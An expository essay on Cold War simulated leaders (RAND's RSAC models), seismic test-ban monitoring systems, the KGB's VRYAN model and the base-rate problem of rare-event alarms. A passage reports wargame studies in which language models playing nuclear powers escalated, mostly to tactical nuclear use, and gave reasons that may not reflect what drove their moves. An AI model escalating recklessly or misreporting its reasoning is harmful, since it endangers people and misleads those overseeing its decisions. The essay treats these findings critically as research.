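The leader program first assesses the situation by combining details from the simulation, such as troop positions, losses and surviving nuclear weapons, into a few broad judgements. "Status" describes how the war is going, "prospects" where it is probably heading, and "risks" how badly it could turn out. Davis and colleagues chose these terms because they thought leaders talk this way at the end of a long briefing.

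Combining the details requires trade-offs that no formula can settle. For example, the prototype of Ivan K has a rule for judging a nuclear war in Europe that has not yet reached the strategic level. The rule counts his goals as met only if his army has reached its objectives and he has at least twice NATO's nuclear strength in the theatre. If the army has succeeded but the ratio is 1.6, the rule rates the situation as only "progress". If the ratio has fallen to 0.6, it rates the situation as "serious losses", however far his army has advanced. Another analyst could reasonably choose different thresholds, and Davis and colleagues suspected that a realistic leader would care less about the ratio than about what each side's weapons could still do.

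Events elsewhere count mainly if they are worse than the leader expected. Ivan K would expect to lose some ships in the Indian Ocean while fighting the Americans in Iran, so those losses alone would not alarm him. A worldwide naval war would concern him more.

One of the rules for risk covers a long-standing worry in nuclear crises, the fear of striking second. It uses an estimate of how much worse the balance of intercontinental weapons would be if the leader waited for the other side to fire first. Suppose the Soviet Union would have 1.2 times as many surviving weapons as the United States if it struck first, but only 0.6 times as many if it struck second. Waiting would then reduce the ratio by 50 per cent. The prototype rates the risks as "high" when a reduction of about that size is combined with warning that NATO is about to use nuclear weapons. Analysts can vary the estimate, and the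 same warning is treated as more dangerous when waiting would worsen the balance more.

The program next revises its assumptions about the opponent. Davis and colleagues sketched six versions of the United States as a Soviet leader might imagine it:

- Blue 1 reacts slowly, won't escalate further and might even surrender to avoid a large war.
- Blue 2 will go as far as a demonstrative nuclear strike in Europe, but no further.
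- Blue 3 will follow NATO's declared policy to the end, including an all-out attack on the Soviet Union.
- Blue 4 is quicker than Blue 3 and may act without full NATO approval.
- Blue 5 is decisive but will avoid endangering American territory unless national survival requires it.
- Blue 6 will strike first at almost any level to avoid losing.

A short table determines when Ivan K switches from one assumed opponent to another. If he starts by assuming Blue 1 and a conventional war in Europe then produces warning of NATO nuclear use, he switches to Blue 3. If the warning points to something worse than nuclear war in Europe, he switches to Blue 6. This learning is limited because he can only move between opponents that an analyst has already described. Shukiar points out that a model leader can also overreact and settle on an opponent more extreme than the one he faces.

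The program then makes three decisions, each narrowing the choice of plans. Escalation guidance sets the level of war the leader will accept. Operational objectives set what his forces should achieve, such as occupying West Germany and Denmark. Operational strategy sets how they should do it, for instance by attacking along two main routes instead of three. Davis and colleagues left the leader's deeper aims implicit in the rules instead of making them a separate step, because they thought a president would hardly open a crisis meeting by reviewing whether the United States ought to survive.

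The chosen plan still needs its settings, including who may use nuclear weapons. In one illustrative table, the Soviet global command and the commander facing central Europe have permission once a demonstrative nuclear strike has taken place in Europe, but the commanders on the flanks do not. Most people writing leader models would copy such settings from a standard file after a quick check. This is convenient, but a very important choice could enter a model almost unnoticed.

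### Testing the plan by look-ahead

Before carrying out the plan, the program tests it in a simulation within the main one, which the RSAC called a look-ahead. It saves the complete state of the game and replaces the real opponent with the leader's idea of the opponent. It then runs the war forward, records the result and restores the saved game. Davis and colleagues compared this to the staff work that follows a leader's tentative decision. A look-ahead might show that the plan needs troops who are already fighting elsewhere, or that the enemy would probably attack during the preparations.

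Shukiar describes two of these tests. One estimates what will happen if the leader changes nothing, and the other tries the new plan against standards of success written into that plan. The leader program is usually running because events have broken a bound in the old plan, so continuing that plan in the first test would immediately break the bound again. The builders therefore switched off the bounds during that test. The program could examine the results after 3 and 14 days, but the prototypes made little use of the test because the RSAC had built them before the whole system worked properly.

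Look-ahead could also continue without end. If Ivan imagines an American president who looks ahead, that president must imagine an Ivan, who must imagine a president, and so on. If every leader tests three plans, and each test makes the other side test three of its own, the computer would have to run 81 simulations at the fourth level. The RSAC prevented this by having imagined opponents use only rules. Davis and colleagues argued that little was lost, because a leader's guess about what his opponent thinks he is thinking contains very little information.

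They had more trouble deciding what the imagined opponent should know. By default, Ivan's imagined American knows everything that has happened so far, including which war plan the Soviet Union has been following. If Ivan has been hiding something, the imagined American knows too much, so an analyst who wants to model deception has to write an exception. For example, if the Soviet Union has disabled American warning systems, the imagined president should not learn of a missile launch until the warheads land. Without such exceptions, plans that rely on secrecy will look worse in the test than they should.

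If a plan fails, the program moves down a ranked list, normally trying other strategies, then other objectives, and only then another level of escalation. If nothing works, it notifies a human operator. The program takes the first plan that passes, which may not be the best one. Davis and colleagues defended this as realistic because leaders rarely compare many options in depth.

A more serious weakness is that each test followed a single best estimate of the future. Suppose a limited nuclear strike has a 70 per cent chance of making NATO back down and a 30 per cent chance of starting an all-out war. If NATO backs down in the test, the strike passes, just as a strike with no risk of all-out war would. Rules about risk might exclude the plan earlier, but the look-ahead wouldn't detect the danger. The RSAC knew this and planned to add worst-case tests and some random choices at critical points.

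### One crisis, two Ivans

Suppose Soviet troops have invaded West Germany and are advancing. NATO fires a few nuclear weapons at targets in Eastern Europe to show its resolve, which is the option the American model Sam 5 would select if conventional defence were failing. Two rival models of the Soviet leadership, both called Ivan, then each produce a response.

The patient Ivan follows a decision table that Davis and colleagues published as an illustration. In plain English, some of its rows are:

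| War in the main theatre | Events elsewhere | Prospects | Risks | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals met | – | – | – | End the war | None listed |
| Progress | Good | Good | Low | Stay at the present level | General tactical nuclear war in Europe |
| Progress | Marginal | Good | Low | Stay at the present level | General tactical nuclear war in Europe |
| Progress | Good | Good | Marginal | Stay at the present level | General tactical nuclear war in Europe |

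They contrasted him with a purely doctrinal Ivan, who would answer even a demonstrative strike with full-scale nuclear use. They thought American accounts often oversimplified Soviet doctrine, but some analysts did expect this response. An analyst could represent the doctrinal Ivan by making general tactical nuclear war the first choice in the last three rows.

The NATO strike breaks a bound in both leaders' plans, so both programs start. If both leaders judge that the army is making progress, events elsewhere are good, prospects are good and risks are low, the second row applies to both. The patient Ivan looks for a plan that keeps the war at its present level, perhaps with an answering strike of similar size, while the doctrinal Ivan looks for one with nuclear attacks all along the front.

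The patient Ivan's plan must still pass a look-ahead. If he assumes that NATO will act like Blue 2, who will not go beyond a demonstrative strike, the simulated NATO escalates no further and the Soviet army reaches its objectives. The plan then passes, and the war remains limited, at least for now. The doctrinal Ivan's plan also passes its look-ahead, and he starts a general tactical nuclear war. The two leaders reach opposite decisions from the same facts, and an analyst can trace the difference to the order of two entries in a table.

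If the patient Ivan had imagined Blue 3 instead, NATO would continue to escalate in his look-ahead and the limited plan would fail. The program would then move to the second choice, and if that passed, he would give the same order as the doctrinal Ivan. Someone who saw only the orders would think the two leaders were alike. But if NATO could convince the patient Ivan that it would stop after one strike, he would change his mind, whereas the doctrinal Ivan would attack anyway.

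The example also shows which rule a critic might challenge. Risks can hardly be low just after a nuclear explosion, so the rule for assessing risk may be at fault, rather than the choice of response. The critic could change that rule and run the crisis again to see whether it made any difference. This test would not establish which Ivan more closely resembled the Soviet leaders.

### Three different uses

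The RSAC wanted models of leaders mainly to generate scenarios for studies of forces and strategies. Most studies at the time each dealt with only one kind of war, such as a conventional war in Europe or an exchange of intercontinental missiles. A simulation that included leaders could run from a crisis in Iran to a nuclear war, or stop partway because one side gave up. An analyst could then test whether, say, more transport aircraft for American troops would change the outcome with several kinds of Soviet leader. The models need to be plausible for this purpose, but they don't have to predict what a particular leader would do.

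The models could also help people playing a war game. A model could summarize the situation, suggest a decision and give its reasons, and the team could ignore it. It could also replace the Soviet team. This would help because there were never enough specialists to play Soviet leaders, and because a game designed to expose American officials to a certain kind of opponent needs one who behaves the same way each time. In 1986 the advisory function was still under development. Davis and colleagues hoped to test whether a model's suggestions would change teams' decisions, which would have been a valuable experiment.

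The third use was to study deterrence, escalation and how wars end, for which building the model mattered more than running it. Davis and colleagues thought no one had made a major analytic advance in the subject since the early 1960s, and that writing the model's rules would force authors to state the circumstances they left vague in their essays.

Some people objected that military planners should study what an enemy can do, because intentions are too uncertain. Davis and colleagues agreed for many purposes, but argued that a leader who always assumes the worst can become paralysed, and that one who refuses to model the enemy's intentions still acts on unstated assumptions about them. They also noted that Stalin had suffered badly from misjudging Hitler's intentions in 1941, though that example also supports the objection, since Stalin had a model of Hitler and trusted it.

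Another objection is that a crisis involves many decisions, any of which could go several ways. Davis and colleagues answered that a reasonably stable and rational leadership will show patterns, but admitted that this was an "article of faith". The assumption is easier to accept for a choice between familiar war plans than for the first hours after a nuclear strike, when a leadership may be neither stable nor rational. The models also treated each government as one person. A builder could make that person slow or inconsistent to imitate a divided government, but the models did not represent the arguments between ministers and generals that might cause such behaviour.

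### What became of the system

Shukiar reported in 1985 that the combat simulation, called the Force Agent, was already supporting a study of NATO's defences. A person could operate it without the other programs. RAND had also begun work on transferring part of the system to the government. The model leaders were still a research project, and no applied study had used them as of April 1986.

RAND called the mature software the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS). Release 3.0 included two national leaders for each side, far fewer than the Ivans and Sams envisioned in the early papers. Davis described the models' lessons at a June 1988 National Defense University workshop on how to represent Soviet thinking in war games. One of his examples was an assessment of flexible response, NATO's policy of meeting an attack at whatever level seemed necessary, including nuclear use.

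The work closest to the original nuclear purpose came from a project on avoiding nuclear war, funded by the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) applied the approach to the danger that a crisis would lead one side to strike first. Analysts had commonly studied this danger by calculating how many weapons each side would lose by waiting. Davis focused on the people who would make the decision, because an advantage in striking first causes a war only if someone acts on it.

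Later work dealt more with generals' decisions. *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)* (Davis and Howe, 1990) described how the system's analytic war plans represented decisions by theatre commanders, such as how many main sectors to attack. Davis and Howe prepared it for two symposia, one for American military analysts and one for NATO researchers. After the Cold War, RAND developed the system into the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, a simulation of military campaigns.

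The known users were therefore mostly analysts, and they seem to have had more lasting use for the simulated armies than for the simulated leaders. This is understandable, because a planner can compare a rate of advance with past campaigns and exercises but has little to compare with an Ivan's decision to use nuclear weapons. The RSAC built its simulated leaders for peacetime analysis, so their absence from real crises does not mean they failed in that purpose.

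### Language models as simulated leaders

Researchers have since given the same role to language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues from 2024, tested five models in the roles of eight imaginary countries. The models chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five showed some tendency to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

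Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model reviewed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. This sequence closely resembles the RSAC's, although the models wrote out their own reasoning instead of following an analyst's rules.

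The language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the crisis games. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even when it was losing. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

The 95 per cent figure describes these models in this game. It isn't an estimate of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons, or even of how the same models would behave with different instructions. A model given a list of escalating actions that includes nuclear options may treat escalation as part of the exercise. It has also learned from many texts about nuclear strategy and fictional wars, in which crises that end quietly probably feature less. Having human teams play the same game, or adding more ways to compromise to the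 list of actions, would help to separate the effect of the game's design from that of the models.

Language models handle unexpected events better than the RSAC's rules do, which is useful in a war game because players often try things the designers did not foresee. If a Soviet general defected during the crisis, an Ivan would not react unless someone had written a rule about defections. A language model would respond at once, and could propose a move that was not in any library of plans. It could also play a minor ally without months of work by an analyst.

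The rules are better than a language model for finding out why a decision changed. An analyst can swap two entries in the patient Ivan's table and know that nothing else is different. Telling a language model to be "more cautious" may also change how it processes the opponent's signals or the weight it gives to an ally. The reasons it generates for its move are often good but may not be what produced the move, much as officials may misreport the causes of their own judgements.

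Language models also usually vary from one run to the next, so comparisons require many games. Suppose a model uses nuclear weapons in 60 of 100 games with a deadline and 45 of 100 without one. The difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, which is just enough to suggest that the deadline matters. With ten games of each kind, the standard error would be about 22 points, and the same difference would be very weak evidence. The RSAC's prototypes gave repeatable results, so they needed only one run for each version. This makes them easier to study but not more realistic, since a real leader might not decide the same way twice.

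Rival leaders are also harder to create with language models. RAND's analysts could make two Ivans disagree about a specific question, such as whether NATO would stop after one strike. Three commercial models from different makers were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect that common source. A researcher could instead give one model several of the RSAC's essays on imaginary leaders and ask it to play each of them. Running each character through the same crisis many times would show whether it behaves consistently, for example whether the patient Ivan is patient in every run.

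The two methods could also work together. A language model could generate responses to a crisis, including some that no analyst had thought of, while written rules determined which of them a particular Ivan would accept. Analysts would keep control over the assumptions they wanted to compare, and the simulated leader would no longer have to choose from a fixed list. The rules would still need a way to classify each new suggestion. If the language model did that too, it could make a reckless plan acceptable to a cautious Ivan by describing it as limited.

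## Testing the system against events

The patient Ivan and the doctrinal Ivan could both pass verification, which checks that a program applies its rules as the analyst wrote them. For example, a tester might enter a NATO mobilization and check that the program raised its level of strategic warning. But the two Ivans give opposite orders in the same crisis, so they can't both be accurate models of the same Soviet leadership. Finding out which is wrong requires validation, which depends on evidence from outside the program.

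The best way to test an expert system is to compare its reports with what actually happened. If events are frequent, a tester can run the program on cases its builders have never seen and count how often it reports something that didn't happen or misses something that did. Precision is the share of the program's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that it reports. A tester needs both figures because a program that constantly reported nuclear tests would miss none, but most of its reports would be false. If events are rare, the tester has to ask experts to review the rules or compare the program's decisions with people's. These tests are weaker because the experts may share the builders' mistakes.

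### How rules located earthquakes and explosions

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth much as an earthquake does, so a government can monitor a ban on nuclear tests with seismometers. Until about 1980 most research dealt with stations thousands of kilometres from the test site. Better instruments then allowed seismologists to detect much smaller explosions by using the high-frequency signals that reach closer stations. Norwegian and American scientists completed an array of instruments called NORESS in 1985 and a nearly identical one, ARCESS, in 1987. A one-kiloton nuclear test should produce a magnitude of about 2.5, and NORESS detected 90 per cent of events of that size out to more than 1,000 kilometres.

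The arrays also recorded many mine blasts and small earthquakes, which had to be sorted. DARPA paid the contractor SAIC and its partners about $7.8 million, mostly for an expert system that would do the first sorting. *Intelligent Array System* (Bache, Anderson and colleagues, 1990) describes the resulting system, which became better known as the Intelligent Monitoring System.

The software began with ordinary signal processing. It registered a detection whenever the ground's recent motion rose far enough above its longer-term average, then measured the wave's arrival time, direction of origin, frequency and speed across the array.

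The expert system then used rules to class each detection as a regional P wave, a regional S wave, a wave from a distant event, or noise. P waves travel faster than S waves, so the program looked for a P followed by an S from roughly the same direction and treated them as one event until it found a contradiction. Further rules gave each wave a more specific name based on its path through the earth. Two named waves were enough to locate the event, since the direction was known and the time between the arrivals gave the distance.

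If the program misnames a seismic wave, it can misjudge the distance to an event. Suppose a mine blast is 400 kilometres away. A P wave travelling at 8 kilometres a second arrives after 50 seconds, and a slow type of S wave called Lg, at 3.5 kilometres a second, arrives after about 114. If the program names both correctly, the gap of 64 seconds gives the right distance. If it mistakes the Lg for a faster type, Sn, which travels at about 4.5 kilometres a second, it calculates a distance of about 660 kilometres. That would place the blast about 260 kilometres too far away, perhaps in another country.

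Direction estimates are imprecise too. An error of one degree shifts the estimated location of an event 1,000 kilometres away by 17.5 kilometres. The program therefore checked for confirmation at the other array. If it found none, it regrouped or relabelled the waves and tried again.

The system then compared the event with earlier ones nearby and tried to identify it, mostly by ruling out a nuclear test. An event deeper than a few kilometres can't be a nuclear explosion, and one that closely resembles earlier blasts at a known mine is probably another blast. People could then concentrate on the events that the system hadn't identified or ruled out as nuclear tests.

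An analyst reviewed the system's automatic version of every event and corrected it where necessary. A second program compared the two versions and marked the rules that the analyst had overruled. After hundreds of events, the builders could see which rules caused the most errors and change them. Nobody could test an Ivan this way, because there was no war to check its decisions against.

### What the error rates were

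The first version ran continuously from 1 October to 25 November 1989. Bratt, Swanger and colleagues report in *Initial results from the Intelligent Monitoring System* (1990) that the final bulletin for those eight weeks contained 1,580 regional events, about 28 a day. More than half were smaller than magnitude 1. For nearly 60 per cent of the events, analysts either left the automatic solution unchanged or moved it by less than 25 kilometres.

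The analysts began with the program's answer, so they may have accepted some locations they would not have chosen themselves. A comparison with the University of Helsinki, which had its own network of stations, avoids this problem. The system detected at least two waves, the minimum needed to locate an event, from 96 per cent of the events above magnitude 2.5. For events in both bulletins, the median distance between the two locations was 23.5 kilometres.

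Many of the errors occurred because the builders had based their rules on data from NORESS, and the rules worked less well on signals from ARCESS, although the two arrays were almost the same. The program had the most trouble with mines in northern Sweden and the Kola Peninsula, where several explosions close together produced overlapping signals. The builders discovered both problems within two months of starting the system.

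By 1993 the system was combining data from five arrays and could also handle distant earthquakes. NORSAR, the Norwegian research centre that operated it, checked a week of its work, from 26 April to 2 May, in *An evaluation of the performance of the Intelligent Monitoring System* (1993). The staff reviewed every event the system had declared, and used independent bulletins and the results of other programs to look for events it had missed.

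| Result | Regional events | Distant events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 384 | 67 | 451 |
| Real but seriously mislocated | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| False | 97 | 8 | 105 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Missed | 15 | 14 | 29 |

The program declared 569 events, of which about 81 per cent were real. It found 460 of the 489 real events in the table, a recall of 94 per cent. It missed 16 per cent of the distant events, compared with 4 per cent of the regional ones.

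These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. An event could be "acceptable" even if the analyst moved it by 50 kilometres or more. An event counted as missed only if the signal processing had supplied detections from which the rules should have built it. If the signal processing failed to detect a wave that the instruments had recorded, the event did not appear in the table. The check therefore mainly tested the rules and did not measure how many explosions the whole system would miss.

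NORSAR also found out why the program produced false events. In 42 of them, the wave measurements contained clues that a new rule could use. Another 15 had supposedly occurred close to an array that recorded nothing. Bad data, such as gaps and spikes, caused 27. In a few cases the analysts rejected an event only because the waves looked wrong to them, a judgment that would be hard to write as a rule.

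The staff considered the 29 missed events more serious than the 105 false ones. An analyst can delete a false event after looking at it, but is unlikely to find an event that never appeared on the screen. Stricter rules would reduce the false events but might also throw out real ones, so the staff concluded that analysts would have to accept some false events. Overall, they judged the system's performance "very satisfactory". This verdict is fairly credible because NORSAR had a competing method, which had matched or beaten an earlier version of the expert system at grouping waves from 77 events.

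### The international data centre and NET-VISA

The same expert system became part of an experimental international data centre near Washington. In 1996 governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature, and its organisation, the CTBTO, set up a permanent International Data Centre in Vienna. The routine there is still broadly the same as it was in Norway. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes how programs detect signals and build events automatically. Analysts then work on the results interactively and publish the surviving events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

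The centre's program for combining detections, called Global Association, had well-known weaknesses. According to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), inadequate monitoring was one of the reasons given when the US Senate declined to ratify the treaty in 1999. Researchers then tried NET-VISA, a Bayesian program that replaces if-then rules with probabilities. It contains estimates of how often events occur in each place, how long waves take to reach each station, how likely each station is to detect them, and how often each station registers noise. The program searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections together.

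NORSAR suggested adding a consistency check for the 15 false events near a silent array. A Bayesian program already treats the array's silence as evidence. If the array detects 95 per cent of events of that size, it misses only 5 per cent, so its silence makes the supposed event about 20 times less likely. If the array was faulty that day and would have detected only half, its silence makes the event only half as likely. A rule that rejected every such event would treat both cases the same.

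In preliminary tests at the CTBTO, reported in 2017, NET-VISA matched 10 per cent more of the analysts' events than the old program did and missed 40 per cent fewer. The two figures are consistent if, for example, the old program found 80 of every 100 events in the analysts' bulletin. NET-VISA would then have found 88, reducing the number missed from 20 to 12. It also found some events that the analysts had missed earlier, so their bulletin was incomplete.

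The CTBTO was cautious about putting NET-VISA into service because governments and seismologists rely on the centre's products. It first made NET-VISA's events available in the analysts' software, where people could check them, and kept the existing program running. Another program, SIGVISA, has been a research system. It works directly with the recorded waves, without first reducing them to a list of detections. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* reports that SIGVISA found significantly more events than existing systems at the same precision and reduced the average location error by a factor of four.

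Earthquakes are frequent enough to make all these comparisons possible, but the comparisons can't settle every question about nuclear tests. The American official Thomas DiNanno claimed that a secret test took place at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO's secretariat reported no seismic event that day consistent with a nuclear explosion. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, sets out three possibilities: the explosion was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or there was no explosion. A state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and Kitov considers the current detection threshold too high to catch a weapon-sized explosion hidden this way. Comparing new signals with recordings of earlier events can lower the threshold, but it can't prove that no explosion took place.

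Instruments at some stations can also help identify an explosion by detecting radioactive gases that may leak from an underground test. CTBTO (2025) reports that by the end of June 2025 it had installed 32 of the 40 planned systems for detecting these gases and certified 26. The centre supplies data and analysis, and member states decide for themselves whether another state has broken the treaty.

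### The KGB's score for the balance of power

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had a computer model to assess whether the United States was becoming strong enough to risk a surprise nuclear attack. The most detailed official account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the US president. It was partly released in 2015. The report relies on intelligence sources, including the defector Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London, and qualifies many details about the model with "reportedly".

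The model's name, VRYAN, was a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. KGB specialists developed the computer model in the 1970s to measure what Soviet writers called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of military, economic and political strength. It came before Operation RYAN, the related campaign in which KGB officers abroad looked for signs that an attack was coming.

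The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements, based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data. The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, preferred 70 for a comfortable margin, and regarded 40 as critical. By 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, received monthly reports.

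Someone had to choose the weights for the model's forty thousand elements. The formula is not public, but suppose the score were a weighted average of three comparisons, with the Soviet economy at 50 per cent of the American one, the armed forces at 60 per cent and technology at 15 per cent. With weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the score is 20 + 24 + 3 = 47. With weights of 30, 30 and 40 per cent, it is 15 + 18 + 6 = 39, which is below the critical threshold, although the three comparisons are unchanged. A seismologist could test both sets of weights on recent earthquakes, but the KGB had no past American surprise attacks to test them on.

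Some of what the model measured was real. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, drawing on American simulations designed to resemble the model, believed that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. The model's weakness was its premise that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The early Cold War is one rough test of that premise, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and a large lead for years afterwards, and it did not attack. A KGB analyst could reasonably have replied that early American arsenals were too small or that Reagan was more dangerous than Truman, but each reply is a judgement about intentions, which the percentage was supposed to make unnecessary.

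### Asking for alarming signs

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a major conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He ordered a special institute to work out what officers abroad should look for and have the instructions ready by November. The institute asked for more time and didn't get it. Some officers thought the rush led to poorly designed requests.

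The list of signs eventually grew long. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, which introduces documents from the East German secret police archives, describes a KGB catalogue from 1984 or 1985 with 292 indicators. Many possible signs of war preparation also occur in peacetime, such as when officials work late on a budget or an army moves fuel for an exercise.

If each of the 292 indicators appears by chance in one week out of 20, headquarters should expect about 15 of them in an ordinary week. If it asks officers to report only the signs they find, it receives 15 alarming reports and hears nothing about the other 277. Ordering a more thorough search can raise the number to 25 without any change in what the Americans are doing, and a model that adds up the reports would then show a growing threat.

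An officer also had little to gain by explaining a sign away. Many senior KGB specialists on American and military affairs apparently had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, but the search was now among the service's highest priorities. An officer could carry out the order by reporting that the lights were on at the defence ministry. Adding that the cleaners had probably left them on could make the officer look careless if a war began.

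The KGB could have reduced the problem by requiring every office to report on the same indicators every week, including those that were absent. After a year it would have known how many indicators to expect in normal times. It could then have measured false alarms, but not the model's ability to detect a real attack. It is unclear how much of the officers' reporting went into the 40,000 elements. Either way, the distortion would have affected the Politburo's impression of the threat, since its members could hear about the reports without a computer.

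### Did the model influence Soviet leaders?

There is better evidence on whether Soviet leaders feared an attack than on whether the computer contributed to their fear. In estimates from May and August 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated the leaders' warnings as propaganda. The advisory board disagreed, citing shorter readiness times for missile submarines, unusual civil defence exercises, and the alert of Soviet aircraft in Germany and Poland during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983. It considered these steps together a sign of real fear among at least some leaders.

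The Wilson Center notes that some historians rank the events of November 1983 as the most dangerous since the Cuban missile crisis, while others take a much less dramatic view. The newly available East German and KGB files cover RYAN's organization well from 1984 but mostly don't cover Able Archer. In March 1984 Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the Americans or were just making propaganda. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, thinks the evidence suggests both.

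There is less evidence about the computer. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA monograph on the war scare, reports that the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate prepared an estimate in early 1981 using a program developed several years earlier. The model therefore probably had some effect inside the KGB. The advisory board thought that a numerical score would have appealed to Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers. But it wrote that how much the model influenced the Politburo was "not clear", and it found no evidence of military plans tied to the score, although a partly censored passage mentions a preemptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40.

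Soviet leaders also had many other reasons to worry. Relations had collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The documents don't show whether the number frightened leaders or whether they welcomed it because it matched a fear they already had. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the model reinforced a fear that had other causes.

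### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Suppose the KGB had built a much better program, with known error rates, that gave a warning each week. In any given week, the chance that an attack is coming is 1 in 10,000. If one is coming, the program sounds an alarm 90 per cent of the time. If not, it sounds a false alarm only 1 per cent of the time. Over an imaginary million weeks, the results would be:

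| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack coming | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No attack coming | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, so an alarm means about a 0.9 per cent chance of attack. Quiet weeks are so much more common than attacks that false alarms in a small share of them far outnumber the correct alarms. A leader who hears that the program is "99 per cent accurate" when nothing is wrong could easily believe that an alarm means a 99 per cent chance of attack.

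For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent, or one false alarm in roughly 210 years. To show that the rate was that low, a tester would have to run the program for some 33,000 weeks, or about 640 years, without a false alarm, because *n* weeks without one show only that the rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The detection rate would be even harder to establish, because measuring it requires attacks for the program to detect.

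If a second warning system had the same error rates and its mistakes were completely independent of the first system's, alarms from both would raise the estimated probability of an attack to about 45 per cent. If both systems used the same officers' reports, the second alarm might add almost no evidence, just as five summaries of one telemetry signal provide no more evidence than one.

The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 is also a guess, and nobody can check it by counting attacks. If the true weekly chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, an alarm would be right about 8 per cent of the time. If it were 1 in 100,000, an alarm would be right 0.09 per cent of the time.

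Locating seismic events is much easier in this respect. NORSAR's program dealt with about 70 real events a day, so false ones made up less than a fifth of its output. Rarity becomes a problem again when analysts look for a nuclear test among all those events. At 70 a day, a network would record about 25,000 real events a year. If one were a nuclear test and the program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, the analysts would have to find the test among about 250 false alarms. That is only about five a week, so they could spend days on each. A leader who receives a missile warning doesn't have days to check it, and missile-warning sensors have also produced false alarms.

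An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response takes little effort and carries little risk. In the example, the alarm raises the estimated chance of an attack from 0.01 to 0.9 per cent, a 90-fold increase. This would justify a telephone call or another look at the satellite photographs, but not firing missiles.

The advisory board similarly recommended that, for each plausible explanation of an opponent's behaviour, intelligence analysts estimate both how likely it is and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. A single score such as 45 leaves out the second estimate. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation for Soviet warnings. But if Soviet leaders were truly afraid and NATO ignored this, an aggressive exercise could have started a war, while taking a bluff seriously would have done relatively little harm.

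### The RSAC's seminar games

The RSAC's builders accepted from the start that they couldn't validate their model leaders as an engineer would validate a program for solving equations. They also restricted the models to large wars and crises between the superpowers, which excluded every type of crisis that had occurred since 1945 except the Cuban missile crisis. Almost no real event could therefore be used to test an Ivan.

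Davis and colleagues proposed other standards. The programs should work properly, run quickly and explain their decisions, requirements that mostly concern verification. For validation, the models should usually perform as well as experienced human control teams, the people who run a war game and supply the moves of absent players. They should include the factors that experienced policymakers thought important. Reviewers should find the models' way of deciding comfortable and reasonably realistic. Working with the models should also help analysts find the assumptions they disagree on.

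The seminar games mainly tested whether the models considered the right factors. Davis and colleagues also watched several of the government's own war games. By April 1986 they claimed that the prototypes already met the last three standards, though they called their conclusion about the games subjective. One reason they gave was that human teams' discussions of escalation were much less sophisticated than people often assumed. They still had to compare the prototypes rigorously with human teams.

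Comparison with actual events was the test most likely to produce an embarrassing result. The builders had organized the seminar games and judged whether their own models covered the discussion. A model can match a simple discussion because both leave out the same things. For example, participants who don't consider that a president might be ill or asleep won't notice that the rules omit this possibility.

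A slightly stricter test would have taken little extra work. The participants could have listed the issues before seeing any of the program, and an outsider could have checked the list against the rules. If they had named 50 issues and the model covered 42, the builders would have had a score of 84 per cent and, more usefully, a list of the eight missing issues. The score would still measure only which issues the model considered, and a model could consider all of them and still make a decision that no Soviet leader would make.

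### What experts and blind comparisons can show

Expert reviewers are good at finding particular mistakes, such as two rules that contradict each other. A retired general can see that a plan uses the same division twice, and a specialist on the Soviet Union can object that an Ivan has ignored his allies. Reviewers are less useful for deciding whether a model is right overall, as their split over Ivan K showed. Even if they had agreed, that would not have shown that the model was right, because political experts did badly in Tetlock's forecasting study.

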